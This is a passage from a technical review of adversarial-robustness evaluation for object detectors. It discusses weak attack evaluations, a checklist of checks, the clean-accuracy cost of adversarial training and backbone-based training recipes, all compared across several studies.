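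No tool appears to have the same standing for detectors as of late 2026. *SemSegBench & DetecBench* comes closest, with fixed settings for PGD and BIM. BIM is essentially PGD without a random start, so these are two versions of one method, and with fixed settings they would not necessarily expose a defence like RobustDet. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) notes that an earlier evaluation covered 13 attacks, only two of them specific to detection. Until a standard tool exists, evaluators have to choose their own attacks and justify them.

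### Warning signs

**An attacked score at or above the clean score suggests that the attack was too weak.** An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so a successful attack should never raise a detector's score. Zhang and Wang tested MTD against DAG and RAP attacks transferred from five other detectors. All ten scores were between 49.1 and 49.5, above MTD's clean mAP of 48.0. Zhang and Wang concluded that MTD was robust to transferred attacks, but the perturbations had done no measurable harm. DAG computed on MTD itself reduced its mAP to 28.5.

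Chen and colleagues' DAG results have the same problem. The fast version of MTD scored 48.6 under DAG and 46.6 on clean images, and another of their detectors, TOAT-6, scored 46.6 under DAG and 43.0 on clean images. The gap was largest for a version with both loss caps set to 8, which scored 45.7 under DAG and only 34.3 on clean images. That detector also scored higher under one step of A_reg, at 38.9, than on clean images. Training may therefore be part of the cause, since a detector trained on attacked images may handle slightly perturbed images better than clean ones. In either case, the DAG score is not evidence of robustness.

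An attack that fails to break an undefended detector at a budget of 8 is a poor test of a defended one. Chen and colleagues' version of DAG left a standard SSD at 29.1, compared with 0.3 in Zhang and Wang's study and 4.9 in Dong and colleagues'. Breaking the standard detector is only a minimum requirement. Dong and colleagues' attack reduced a standard SSD to 1.8 but still missed RobustDet's weakness.

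If mAP stays well above zero under a very large budget, the attack is not working properly. With a budget of 128, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no detector could find the objects.

A very small loss of clean accuracy is a good reason to test a defence more thoroughly, although it does not prove that anything is wrong. Plain adversarial training lowered SSD's clean AP50 by about 21 points in Li and colleagues' tests, whereas RobustDet lost about two points in its developers' tests.

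### A list of checks

The cheapest checks come first, because a failure there makes the later ones pointless.

1. Measure the largest pixel change to confirm that it is within the budget, and compute clean mAP on exactly the images that the attack will use.
2. Attack a standard detector with the same code. At a budget of 8, its AP50 should fall nearly to zero.
3. Compute the attack on the defended detector, with the gradient passing through every part of the defence.
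4. Run at least A_cls and A_cwa with a random start, 20 steps and α = ε/4.
5. Repeat the attack with α = ε/10, ε/2 and ε. A random subset of images is enough to begin with.
6. On the same subset, plot mAP against the number of steps, up to 100 or more, and add a few restarts. If the score is still falling, use more steps on the full test set.
7. Raise the budget until mAP is close to zero.
8. Transfer an attack from a detector with the same backbone and plain adversarial training. If it does more damage than the direct attack, return to check 3.
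9. Design at least one attack around the way the defence works.
10. Report the lowest mAP from any attack as the main result, along with the score and full settings of each attack. Release the trained model so that others can try to lower the score.

*LipSSD*, from July 2026, evaluates models that limit how quickly the output can change with the input. It measures the attack budget with the L2 norm on pixel values from 0 to 1. On VOC's 300 × 300 images, a budget of 3 allows an average change of about 1.5 levels out of 255.

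The evaluation has several strengths. It attacks the defended models directly with six attacks: A_cls, A_reg, DAG and three from the TOG family, which make the detector miss objects, mislabel them or detect ones that aren't there. On VOC, every attack with a budget of 3 reduces the standard SSD's score to 2.6 or less. The paper also plots scores over a range of budgets.

The paper is weaker on attack settings. The researchers ran PGD for 40 steps, DAG for 100 and TOG for 50 so that every attack would reach its budget. Reaching the budget does not ensure a strong attack, since a single large step can do that. The paper gives no step size, does not mention random starts or restarts, and has no plot of results against the number of steps. RobustDet's failure would have been hard to spot in an evaluation with the same gaps.

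Two of its comparisons also fail the early checks. For LARD, a dataset of airport runways, the main table gives clean scores for the full test set but attacked scores for only 1,000 images. On the driving dataset KITTI, an FCOS version of the defence scores 74.7 both on clean images and under the TOG attack that changes labels. But a standard FCOS falls only from 78.7 to 66.7 under that attack, so the attack is too weak at this budget to show much about the defence.

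Reporting the lowest score would change one of *LipSSD*'s main conclusions. At a budget of 5 on VOC, it compares an SSD trained with MTD with a version that adds its own constraint:

| Detector | Clean | A_cls | A_reg | DAG | TOG, false objects | TOG, hidden objects | TOG, wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD with MTD | 64.1 | 16.8 | 33.3 | 15.1 | 32.6 | 33.1 | 38.4 |
| With the added constraint | 61.2 | 13.2 | 31.9 | 20.3 | 36.2 | 34.7 | 53.7 |

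Adding the constraint makes the detector slightly less robust to an attacker who can choose the most damaging attack. Under that attack, the SSD with MTD scores 15.1 and the constrained version scores 13.2. The paper emphasises gains of up to 15 points, but these are on attacks that the detectors were not trained on.

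## Measuring the clean accuracy that is lost

An evaluation should measure both how the detector performs under a strong attack and how much accuracy on ordinary images it lost through adversarial training. Measuring this loss requires no attack, but it does require a standard detector for comparison, and several published figures are wrong because they compare against the wrong one.

### Points and percentages

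The clean cost of adversarial training is the clean mAP of the standard detector minus that of the adversarially trained one, with all else equal. Dividing it by the standard detector's score gives the relative cost:

$$C = \mathrm{mAP}_{\mathrm{std}} - \mathrm{mAP}_{\mathrm{adv}}, \qquad C_{\mathrm{rel}} = \frac{C}{\mathrm{mAP}_{\mathrm{std}}}$$

The same loss in points can be a very different percentage of the original score. Li and colleagues' SSD fell from an AP50 of 76.2 to 54.8 on VOC, and Chen and colleagues' SSD fell from 45.1 to 23.7 on COCO. Both lost 21.4 points, which is 28% of the original score on VOC and 47% on COCO. Points are convenient for weighing the loss against a gain in robust mAP, but percentages are better for comparing datasets or metrics on which standard detectors start from different levels. A report should give both, and the two scores they come from.

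### What the baseline must share

The two detectors should differ only in whether training included an attack. Any other difference that affects clean mAP distorts the measured cost.

Detector design, backbone and input size all have large effects on clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues' standard SSD scores 75.2 on VOC with a VGG16 backbone and 80.6 with ResNet-50, so comparing a robust ResNet-50 model with the VGG16 baseline would understate the loss in clean accuracy by more than five points.

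Differences in normalisation layers are easier to overlook. Batch normalisation rescales a network's internal features using statistics from each training batch, and only some versions of SSD include it. *LipSSD* reports a clean AP50 of 46.6 for MTD with batch normalisation and 64.1 without it. Its only standard SSD has no batch normalisation and scores 78.7, so the loss is 14.6 points without these layers and unknown with them. Subtracting 46.6 from 78.7 gives 32.1 points, which combines the effects of adversarial training and batch normalisation. The 14.6-point loss is not comparable with losses at ε = 8, because the training attack was much weaker, with an L2 budget that allowed an average change of only about half a level per pixel value.

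The training images, starting weights and length of training should match too. Li and colleagues first trained each VOC detector on clean images and used it as the baseline. They then trained it further on adversarial images, for 240 passes through the data with SSD and 24 with Faster R-CNN, so the robust detectors had more training than their baselines. A stricter comparison would give the baseline the same amount of extra training on clean images. If this raised its score, the loss of clean accuracy would be larger than the published scores imply.

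Both detectors also need the same evaluation code, because switching between 11-point and all-point interpolation alone can change AP by about one percentage point.

Running the adversarial training code with ε = 0 is a simple way to meet all these conditions, because it leaves the images unaltered and changes nothing else. However, settings chosen for adversarial training may work poorly for ordinary training, which would weaken the baseline and make the loss of clean accuracy look too small. The evaluator should therefore also train a standard detector with its usual settings and report its clean accuracy if it is higher.

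The choice of baseline matters just as much for image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 adversarially trained classifiers from the RobustBench leaderboard with standard models, a comparison that papers on robust classifiers rarely make. On ImageNet, the robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate than standard models with the same architecture, and 17.9 points less accurate than the best standard model. The 8.5-point gap estimates the effect of adversarial training. The 17.9-point gap is the accuracy a user loses by choosing a robust model over the most accurate one available, and is not a clean cost in the sense used here.

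Comparing a robust classifier with a standard model that only approximately matches it can also be misleading. For about half of the classifiers, Bunzel found no published accuracy for a standard model with exactly the same architecture and used a related one. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, keeping only the exact matches reduces the average accuracy loss from 17.5 to 14.0 points, but this leaves only 10 of the 38 models. Bunzel also corrected one baseline that had made a robust classifier look 21 points more accurate than its standard counterpart.

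### A faulty subtraction

Dong and colleagues state that adversarial training lowers a detector's clean performance by "nearly 30%". They compare MTD's published mAP of 48.0 with the 77.5 of their own standard SSD. Zhang and Wang, who developed MTD, had a standard SSD that scored 72.1. They trained their detectors from scratch with batch normalisation, whereas Dong and colleagues removed batch normalisation and started adversarial training from a model already trained on clean images. MTD lost 24.1 points against its own baseline, and the other 5.4 points come from the difference between the two standard detectors.

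The percentage sign is a second error, because the difference of 29.5 is in points. That difference is 38% of 77.5, but MTD's actual relative loss in clean accuracy is 33%.

The same problem affects other comparisons in Dong and colleagues' tables:

| Defence and dataset | Clean AP50 | Loss from Dong and colleagues' SSD | Loss from the defence's own baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| MTD, VOC | 48.0 | 29.5 (from 77.5) | 24.1 (from 72.1) |
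| CWAT, VOC | 51.3 | 26.2 (from 77.5) | 23.9 (from 75.2) |
| MTD, fast version, COCO | 24.2 | 17.8 (from 42.0) | 20.9 (from 45.1) |
| CWAT, COCO | 23.7 | 18.3 (from 42.0) | 21.4 (from 45.1) |

The mismatched baseline overstates how much clean accuracy the older defences lose on VOC. On COCO, it understates the loss by about three points because Chen and colleagues, who trained both of those detectors, had a more accurate standard SSD than Dong and colleagues. Readers therefore cannot correct for the error by assuming it always goes in the same direction.

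Mixed baselines also appear elsewhere. In Chen and colleagues' table, the two single-loss detectors whose clean scores match Zhang and Wang's are listed below a standard SSD at 75.2, not 72.1. *Object Detectors in the Open Environment*, a survey by Liang, Wang and colleagues (2024), lists the 77.5 above MTD's 48.0 and CWAT's 51.3. It notes that the results come from the original papers, but a reader who subtracts one row from another will make the same mistake.

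In other cases there is no baseline to subtract from. Zhang and Wang trained six robust detectors on COCO but give a clean score for only one standard detector, an SSD with VGG16:

| Robust detector | Clean AP50 | Standard detector | Clean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSD, VGG16 | 27.8 | 39.8 | 12.0 |
| SSD, DarkNet53 | 20.9 | Not reported | Unknown |
| SSD, ResNet-50 | 18.0 | Not reported | Unknown |
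| RFB, ResNet-50 | 24.7 | Not reported | Unknown |
| FSSD, DarkNet53 | 23.5 | Not reported | Unknown |
| YOLO, DarkNet53 | 24.0 | Not reported | Unknown |

RFB and FSSD are single-pass detectors related to SSD. The SSD with ResNet-50 may score low because adversarial training harmed it more than the VGG16 version, or because this design does poorly when trained from scratch, even on clean images. Only a comparison with a standard SSD with ResNet-50, otherwise trained in the same way, could distinguish between the two explanations.

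### How much detectors have lost

The next table includes only results with a baseline from the same study. None of these detectors had an adversarially pre-trained backbone, which can reduce the loss of clean accuracy. ε is the maximum perturbation size used in training.

| Dataset and metric | ε | Detector | Study and training method | Standard | Robust | Cost in points | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
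| VOC AP50 | 8 | SSD | Zhang and Wang, MTD | 72.1 | 48.0 | 24.1 | 33% |
| VOC AP50 | 8 | SSD | Chen and colleagues, CWAT | 75.2 | 51.3 | 23.9 | 32% |
| VOC AP50 | 8 | SSD | Li and colleagues, plain | 76.2 | 54.8 | 21.4 | 28% |
| VOC AP50 | 8 | Faster R-CNN | Li and colleagues, plain | 80.4 | 58.5 | 21.9 | 27% |
| COCO AP50 | 8 | SSD | Zhang and Wang, MTD | 39.8 | 27.8 | 12.0 | 30% |
| COCO AP50 | 8 | SSD | Chen and colleagues, CWAT | 45.1 | 23.7 | 21.4 | 47% |
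| COCO AP | 4 | Faster R-CNN | Li and colleagues, plain | 40.5 | 24.4 | 16.1 | 40% |
| COCO AP | 4 | FCOS | Li and colleagues, plain | 41.9 | 22.6 | 19.3 | 46% |
| COCO AP | 4 | DN-DETR | Li and colleagues, plain | 41.4 | 28.4 | 13.0 | 31% |

On VOC, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by about 21 to 24 points, or roughly 30% of the baseline. The results are fairly close across studies, even though the training methods differed. The method also made little difference within one study, in which Li and colleagues' SSD lost 20.9 points with MTD, 21.4 with plain adversarial training and 22.0 with CWAT.

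This range covers results that the researchers chose to present as their main ones or obtained by careful retraining. Less successful training lowers clean accuracy further. Plain adversarial training reduced the clean accuracy of Zhang and Wang's SSD to 38.7, a drop of 33.4 points. Chen and colleagues tried different caps on the losses in the training attack, and the drop in clean accuracy ranged from 21.7 points with both caps at 2 to 40.9 with both at 8. A developer whose detector drops 35 points on VOC therefore has reason to check the training settings before concluding that robustness requires such a drop.

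The relative loss of clean accuracy on COCO varies more, from about 30% to 47%. Part of the spread comes from differences between studies. Zhang and Wang's MTD-trained SSD lost 12.0 points, but Chen and colleagues' own implementation of MTD lost 26.1 points in the full version and 20.9 in the fast one. Training length may be one reason. Zhang and Wang's learning-rate schedule extends to about 69 passes through the COCO training images, whereas Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an existing SSD and last cut the learning rate at the 20th pass. If that was too short for the robust detectors to recover their accuracy, some of the measured loss is due to insufficient training.

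The cost also depends on the metric. These are the costs for Li and colleagues' three COCO detectors at two overlap thresholds:

| Detector | AP50, standard to robust | Cost | AP75, standard to robust | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 62.2 to 41.2 | 21.0 (34%) | 44.0 to 25.5 | 18.5 (42%) |
| FCOS | 60.9 to 35.6 | 25.3 (42%) | 45.4 to 23.7 | 21.7 (48%) |
| DN-DETR | 61.9 to 44.8 | 17.1 (28%) | 43.9 to 29.9 | 14.0 (32%) |

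All three detectors lose fewer points of AP75 than of AP50, because their AP75 is lower to begin with. But they lose a larger share of their baseline AP75, so the boxes of robust detectors fit less well even on clean images. AP50 therefore understates the relative loss for applications that need accurate boxes.

A detector can also become less confident without any form of AP falling. Dong and colleagues found that, on clean images, most of the boxes an MTD detector returned with a confidence above 0.3 had scores of only around 0.7. A system with a threshold of 0.8 could therefore lose many correct detections. The study gives no matching figure for a standard SSD, so the size of the loss in confidence is unknown.

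### Why detectors lose clean accuracy

Dong and colleagues attribute the lost clean accuracy to the conflict between learning from clean images and learning from attacked ones, which RobustDet is meant to avoid. To test for this conflict, they took an SSD already trained with MTD, trained it for a few more steps on one batch of images, and measured how the loss changed on another batch. The loss fell for most images when both batches were clean, but rose for most images when one batch was clean and the other attacked. Training on attacked images harmed performance on clean images more than training on clean images harmed performance on attacked ones.

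They also compared the gradients that the two kinds of image produce for the network's weights, using a measure they call gradient entanglement:

$$R = \frac{g_{\mathrm{clean}}^{\top}\, g_{\mathrm{adv}}}{\lVert g_{\mathrm{adv}} \rVert^2}$$

In the MTD detector, R was generally high, with some negative values in the first few layers. Dong and colleagues regard both the high and the negative values as signs of interference, because they expect the two gradients to be nearly unrelated once a detector has learned the features that clean and attacked images share. Only the negative values are direct evidence of a conflict, because a small training step of size η on attacked images changes the clean loss by about −η times the product in the numerator of R. If the product is positive, the step also lowers the clean loss.

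The tests on loss are therefore better evidence than the gradients. They show a conflict in one trained SSD, but not how many of the 24 lost points it explains. RobustDet's results might have helped settle this, since it showed almost no such interference and lost only about two points of clean mAP. But it turned out to have almost no robustness to small-step attacks, so it may have avoided the conflict by not learning to resist those attacks.

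There is also a theoretical argument that robustness conflicts with clean accuracy. Some image features help identify an object but change easily under a small perturbation. A robust model has to rely on them less, so it loses their benefit on clean images. Bunzel cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues, who argue that the trade-off is inherent and not merely a result of poor training. Bunzel notes that such work relies on theory or small experiments, so it does not predict how much clean accuracy a detector will lose.

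Small objects are another possible cause. Zhang and Wang's robust detector had trouble with them, but so do standard detectors. Li and colleagues' COCO results allow a better test, because they give clean AP by object size before and after plain adversarial training:

| Detector | Small objects | Medium objects | Large objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 24.3 to 13.1 (−46%) | 44.1 to 26.3 (−40%) | 52.6 to 31.9 (−39%) |
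| FCOS | 26.4 to 12.5 (−53%) | 45.5 to 24.3 (−47%) | 54.4 to 29.5 (−46%) |
| DN-DETR | 19.4 to 10.7 (−45%) | 45.6 to 31.4 (−31%) | 62.0 to 44.7 (−28%) |

With every detector, AP falls by the largest proportion on small objects. In absolute terms, though, AP on large objects falls by 17 to 25 points, which is more than it falls on small ones. Small objects therefore cannot be the main cause of the lost accuracy, although they may explain part of it, especially for DN-DETR.

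Li and colleagues suggest that a shortage of data explains the loss in clean accuracy. They cite research suggesting that adversarial training needs far more images than ordinary training, while detection datasets are small compared with ImageNet. Yet the relative loss is higher on COCO than on VOC, even with half the perturbation budget and about seven times as many training images. This does not refute the explanation, because COCO also has four times as many classes and harder scenes. Training standard and robust detectors on a quarter, half and all of the COCO images would test directly whether the gap narrows with more data, but none of these studies reports doing this.

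Longer training does not seem to make up for the lack of data. Li and colleagues started from ordinary backbones and extended adversarial training on VOC to ten times its usual length, but robustness improved slightly and then levelled off.

Part of the loss comes from the backbone used to start adversarial training. In another of Li and colleagues' experiments, Faster R-CNN adversarially trained on VOC reached a clean AP50 of 44.6 when it started with an ordinary ImageNet backbone, and 58.5 when it started with the backbone of a standard detector already trained on VOC. The standard detector scored 80.4, so the change of backbone reduced the loss from 35.8 to 21.9 points. Robustness also improved, with AP50 under A_cls rising from 15.7 to 19.0.

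Changing the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, had a smaller and less consistent effect. Replacing SGD with AdamW raised clean AP50 from 44.6 to 48.4 with the ImageNet backbone but lowered it from 58.5 to 54.2 with the VOC backbone. These results show that better training can avoid some of the measured loss in clean accuracy, though part of it may be inherent.

### Comparison with image classifiers

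Dong and colleagues say that image classifiers, unlike detectors, usually lose only a little clean accuracy. Bunzel's figures partly support this. Across 30 ImageNet classifiers tested at ε = 4, the average loss was 8.5 points, or about 10% of the standard models' accuracy. At the same budget, Li and colleagues' COCO detectors lost between 31% and 46% of their AP.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. One ImageNet classifier lost 20.5 points, while another was 0.4 points more accurate than its baseline. The loss also depends on the dataset. At ε = 8, it averaged 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100. Classifiers can therefore also lose a lot of accuracy on harder tasks.

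A closer comparison uses the same backbone, ResNet-50, for classification and detection. *FrameShield* (2025), a paper on detecting unusual events in video, cites ImageNet accuracies of 75.8% for the standard ResNet-50 and 65.8% for the robust version, a relative loss of 13%. Li and colleagues' Faster R-CNN, with the same backbone, lost 34% of its AP50 on COCO.

Some of this gap may come from the metrics. Classification accuracy depends only on choosing the right label for an image, whereas AP also depends on finding and placing every object. The models also differ, since the classifiers come from a leaderboard that collects years of work on robust training, while the detectors in this comparison started from ordinary backbones. Bunzel's ImageNet baselines use the original training recipes, not newer ones that give higher accuracy, so recent classifiers may lose more clean accuracy than these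 figures suggest.

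## What raises or lowers the clean cost

The amount of clean accuracy a detector loses in adversarial training depends heavily on the backbone it starts from. On VOC, a better starting backbone and training settings to suit it reduced a Faster R-CNN's drop in clean AP50 from 21.9 points to 10.7, and also made the detector much more robust.

### Starting from an adversarially pre-trained backbone

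Earlier defences started from a backbone trained on clean ImageNet images and introduced attacked images only when detection training began. Li and colleagues use attacked images in both stages:

1. Take a backbone that has already gone through adversarial training on ImageNet. For most of their detectors, they used a publicly available ResNet-50.
2. Attach the usual detection modules without changing their design.
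3. Put the whole detector through plain adversarial training on VOC or COCO, using free training with m = 4.
4. Use the AdamW optimiser, with a learning rate for the backbone that is one tenth of the rate for the rest of the detector.
5. Leave all other settings at the detector's defaults.

Adversarial pre-training on ImageNet takes three to four times as long as ordinary pre-training, because it usually adds two or three PGD steps to each update. Developers who download an adversarially pre-trained backbone avoid that training time.

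The table compares this recipe with plain adversarial training from an ordinary backbone. The VOC detectors were trained at a budget of 8 and the COCO detectors at 4.

| Dataset and metric | Detector | Standard | Robust, ordinary backbone | Robust, new recipe | Old cost | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC AP50 | SSD | 76.2 | 54.8 | 58.2 | 21.4 | 18.0 (24%) |
| VOC AP50 | Faster R-CNN | 80.4 | 58.5 | 69.7 | 21.9 | 10.7 (13%) |
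| COCO AP | Faster R-CNN | 40.5 | 24.4 | 29.9 | 16.1 | 10.6 (26%) |
| COCO AP | FCOS | 41.9 | 22.6 | 30.5 | 19.3 | 11.4 (27%) |
| COCO AP | DN-DETR | 41.4 | 28.4 | 31.8 | 13.0 | 9.6 (23%) |

Robustness also improved in every row. Under A_cls, the AP50 of Faster R-CNN on VOC rose from 19.0 to 32.2, and the COCO AP of the other three models in the table rose by 4 to 6 points.

The SSD row is harder to interpret because Li and colleagues specify a ResNet-50 for the new models but do not name the backbone of their SSD baselines. If the baselines used VGG16, as earlier SSD studies did, the new cost of 18.0 comes from comparing two different networks.

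With the new recipe, the choice of training attack made little difference to clean accuracy. Faster R-CNN reached a clean AP50 of 70.0 with MTD, 69.0 with CWAT and 69.7 with plain adversarial training.

The new recipe helped most on large objects. On COCO, it raised the robust Faster R-CNN's clean AP from 31.9 to 40.7 on large objects, but only from 13.1 to 15.0 on small ones. All three COCO detectors still lose 36% to 38% of their AP on small objects, compared with 20% to 25% on large ones. One possible reason is that ImageNet photographs tend to show a single large object, so pre-training on them teaches the backbone little about small ones.

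### How much of the gain comes from the backbone

The new recipe also changes the optimiser and the backbone's learning rate, so the whole gain of 11.2 points on VOC cannot be credited to adversarial pre-training. Li and colleagues' ablations, which vary one setting at a time, make it possible to separate the three changes for Faster R-CNN:

| Starting backbone | Optimiser | Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | A_cls |
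|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a standard VOC detector | SGD | Full | 58.5 | 19.0 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | SGD | Full | 64.7 | 29.0 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | SGD | One tenth | 67.9 | 31.1 |
| Adversarially pre-trained | AdamW | One tenth | 69.7 | 32.2 |

Changing the backbone alone adds 6.2 points of clean AP50, a little over half of the clean gain, and 10.0 points under A_cls, about three quarters of the gain in robustness. The lower learning rate and the optimiser add the rest.

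This comparison understates the effect of adversarial pre-training, because the backbone in the first row had already been trained on VOC. Adversarial pre-training raises clean AP50 by 20.1 points over an ordinary ImageNet backbone, which reached 44.6 with the same settings.

Li and colleagues suggest that robustness in the early layers matters most because a perturbation grows as it passes through a network. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier trained on 100 ImageNet classes into two halves with about the same number of weights, then trained one half adversarially while freezing the other. Training the early half gave 80.6% accuracy on clean images and 38.6% under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 4. Training the late half gave 76.2% and 9.9%. A detection head comes after the whole backbone, so it is probably even less able to repair features that an attack has distorted.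 Because the experiment used a classifier, it supports this explanation for detectors only indirectly.

### Stronger backbones

Li and colleagues also tried ConvNeXt-T, a newer convolutional network with about as many weights as ResNet-50. The adversarially trained version keeps 48.8% accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack, compared with 36.4% for ResNet-50. With this backbone, clean COCO AP rose to 34.3 for Faster R-CNN, 35.6 for FCOS and 34.2 for DN-DETR, and AP under A_cls rose by 3 to 4 points.

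The clean cost of these detectors is unknown, because Li and colleagues give no results for standard detectors with ConvNeXt-T. It is probably more than the 6 to 7 points by which these detectors score below the standard ResNet-50 ones, because a standard ConvNeXt-T detector would probably be more accurate than a standard ResNet-50 one.

A comparison by Li and colleagues indicates how the cost changes with the quality of the pre-training. They tested two adversarially trained versions of ConvNeXt-T from different research groups, one with 44.4% accuracy under AutoAttack and the other with 48.8%. Both have the same architecture and would share the same standard baseline, so any gain in clean AP is an equal reduction in cost. The more robust version lowered the cost by 1.7 points for Faster R-CNN, 1.8 for FCOS and 0.3 for DN-DETR. It also raised AP under A_cls by 1.3 to 2.0 points.

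In a further experiment, they added three blocks to the ConvNeXt-T backbone and made the detection modules smaller. Clean AP rose by 0.5 to 1.0 points and AP under A_cls by 0.4 to 1.2, with no loss of speed. The redesign improved the robust detectors, but it may not have lowered the clean cost, because it might improve a standard detector just as much.

### The backbone's learning rate

An adversarially pre-trained backbone helps only if detection training does not overwrite what it has learned. Li and colleagues trained the same Faster R-CNN on VOC with six learning rates for the backbone, given here as fractions of the rate for the rest of the detector:

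| Backbone learning rate | Clean AP50 | A_cls |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (frozen) | 64.5 | 30.0 |
| 0.01 | 67.5 | 30.8 |
| 0.05 | 69.0 | 31.1 |
| 0.1 | 69.7 | 32.2 |
| 0.2 | 63.4 | 28.5 |
| 1 | 54.2 | 21.2 |

Clean accuracy and robustness both peak when the backbone learns at one tenth of the full rate, so tuning this rate does not involve a trade-off between them. A frozen backbone cannot adapt to the new images, and one that learns too fast loses its useful features. At the full rate, the detector does little better than one trained with the same optimiser from an ordinary VOC-trained backbone, which scored 54.2 on clean images and 20.0 under A_cls.

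Clean AP50 falls steeply when the rate rises above 0.1. Doubling the rate to 0.2 lowers clean AP50 by 6.3 points, whereas halving it to 0.05 lowers AP50 by only 0.7. A developer who can test only a few values should therefore start low. The best rate may depend on the optimiser, since the full rate still gave 64.7 on clean images with SGD.

### The number of replays

Free training uses each batch m times in a row. Changing this number of replays can trade clean accuracy for robustness, unlike changing the backbone's learning rate. The table lists Li and colleagues' results for Faster R-CNN on VOC, giving clean AP50 and AP50 under A_cls for each setting. One setting dominates another if it scores higher on both.

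| Training | Clean AP50 | A_cls | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, no attacks | 80.4 | 0.1 | – |
| m = 2 | 75.7 | 25.7 | – |
| m = 4, twice as long | 70.1 | 31.2 | – |
| m = 4 | 69.7 | 32.2 | – |
| Ten-step PGD | 68.9 | 32.4 | – |
| m = 6 | 64.7 | 31.1 | m = 4 |
| m = 4, frozen backbone | 64.5 | 30.0 | m = 4 |
| m = 4, ordinary backbone | 58.5 | 19.0 | m = 2 and m = 4 |
| m = 4, full backbone rate | 54.2 | 21.2 | m = 2 and m = 4 |

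Six replays give worse results than four on both scores, and the ordinary backbone does worse than the new recipe even with two replays, so neither is a good choice if these two scores are what matter.

The choice between two and four replays depends on the application. Two replays reduce the loss in clean AP50 to 4.7 points, the smallest for any of Li and colleagues' detectors with substantial robustness. Four replays lower clean AP50 by a further 6.0 points but raise AP50 by 6.5 points under A_cls and 7.7 under A_cwa. The differences between the three results around 70 are too small to be meaningful without repeated training runs.

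The way free training reuses perturbations probably explains part of this pattern. The first update on each batch uses a perturbation left over from the previous batch, which acts more like noise than an attack on the new images. These weak updates make up half of the total with two replays but only a quarter with four, so the detector trains on stronger attacks with four. More replays also mean fewer passes through the dataset (12 with two replays, 6 with four and 4 with six), which may be why six replays lower both scores.

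Li and colleagues report the two-replay detector's scores only under their usual 20-step attacks, so a developer who chooses two replays should test the detector with more PGD steps and several step sizes.

### A robust backbone is not enough by itself

In *FROD*, Awais, Zhuang and colleagues (2023) tried to avoid most of the computation that adversarial training requires by relying on the backbone. They tested RetinaNet, a single-pass detector with default boxes, on VOC with ten steps of A_cls at a budget of 8.

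Replacing the ordinary backbone with an adversarially trained one and then training the detector on clean images lowered clean AP50 from 64.8 to 59.6 and gave an AP50 of only 0.6 under attack. Training on clean images had erased the backbone's robustness, a loss that Awais and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting.

Their method, FROD, makes two changes to prevent this. It retrains at most one of the backbone's four blocks of layers, and it updates the batch normalisation statistics, which many detectors keep fixed, on the detection images. A stronger version, FROD-DAT, adds a penalty when the backbone's features drift from those of a frozen copy. It also switches to one-step adversarial training after 30 of the 50 passes through the data.

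| Training | Clean AP50 | Ten steps of A_cls |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary backbone, clean images | 64.8 | 0.01 |
| Robust backbone, clean images | 59.6 | 0.6 |
| FROD without updated statistics | 64.1 | 10.2 |
| FROD | 67.1 | 20.2 |
| FROD-DAT | 64.8 | 25.2 |

*Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2021) reports similar forgetting. Its detectors started from classifiers trained partly on attacked images, and this training had made the classifiers more accurate on ImageNet and more resistant to noise and blur. After fine-tuning on COCO, the detectors were no better on clean or corrupted images than detectors with ordinary backbones.

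These findings are consistent with Li and colleagues' results. Li and colleagues kept training on attacked images, so training favored a robust backbone, but the backbone still lost most of its advantage when trained at the full learning rate with AdamW. The difference in training images also explains why the two studies got different results on freezing. Awais and colleagues trained on clean images and found that retraining more of the backbone raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. In Li and colleagues' study, a slowly trained backbone beat a frozen one on both measures.

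FROD's clean cost is uncertain because neither baseline matches its setup. The main results table lists a standard detector at 75.2, which would make the cost 8.1 points. However, the caption describes the models as RetinaNet, while the scores for that detector and the older defences are the same as those of the SSD models in the CWAT paper. FROD scores 2.3 points higher than the standard RetinaNet at 64.8, but that detector was trained with frozen normalisation statistics and more of its backbone was retrained, so the two differ in more than their starting weights. A fair baseline would use an ordinary backbone trained with FROD's settings. The robust scores are also provisional, since Awais and colleagues do not state the attack's step size.

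### Fine-tuning on precomputed attacks

Several studies report that adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by only a few points, or not at all. This is useful only if the detector also withstands the attacks that matter for its application.

Winter and colleagues fine-tuned COCO-trained detectors on attacked copies of the VOC 2007 training images. The table gives clean mAP on VOC, with the cost relative to fine-tuning on clean images in brackets. The number after each attack's name is its ε value.

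| Fine-tuned on | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| EBAD 10 | 75.4 (0.4) | 76.7 (3.7) |
| Phantom Sponges | 74.1 (1.7) | 78.1 (2.3) |
| OSFD | 73.5 (2.3) | 74.5 (5.9) |
| CAA 30 | 72.2 (3.6) | 76.9 (3.5) |
| EBAD 50 | 68.7 (7.1) | 74.9 (5.5) |
| 75% OSFD, 25% EBAD 50 | 73.0 (2.8) | 74.3 (6.1) |

Training YOLOv3 on OSFD images lowers its clean mAP by 2.3 points and raises its score under OSFD from 8.3 to 69.1. Adding EBAD images to the training set lowers clean mAP by another half a point and raises the score under EBAD 50 from 53.5 to 64.8. Winter and colleagues therefore recommend combining attacks with different aims.

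But the test attacks were probably made for the undefended detectors. Winter and colleagues do not say that they regenerated the attacks after fine-tuning, and the scores suggest they did not. The OSFD-trained YOLOv3 scores 73.9 under CAA 10 and 73.6 under EBAD 10, both slightly above its clean score of 73.5. Li and colleagues computed A_cls on the defended detector itself, and the attack more than halved the AP50 of their Faster R-CNN with a budget of only 8.

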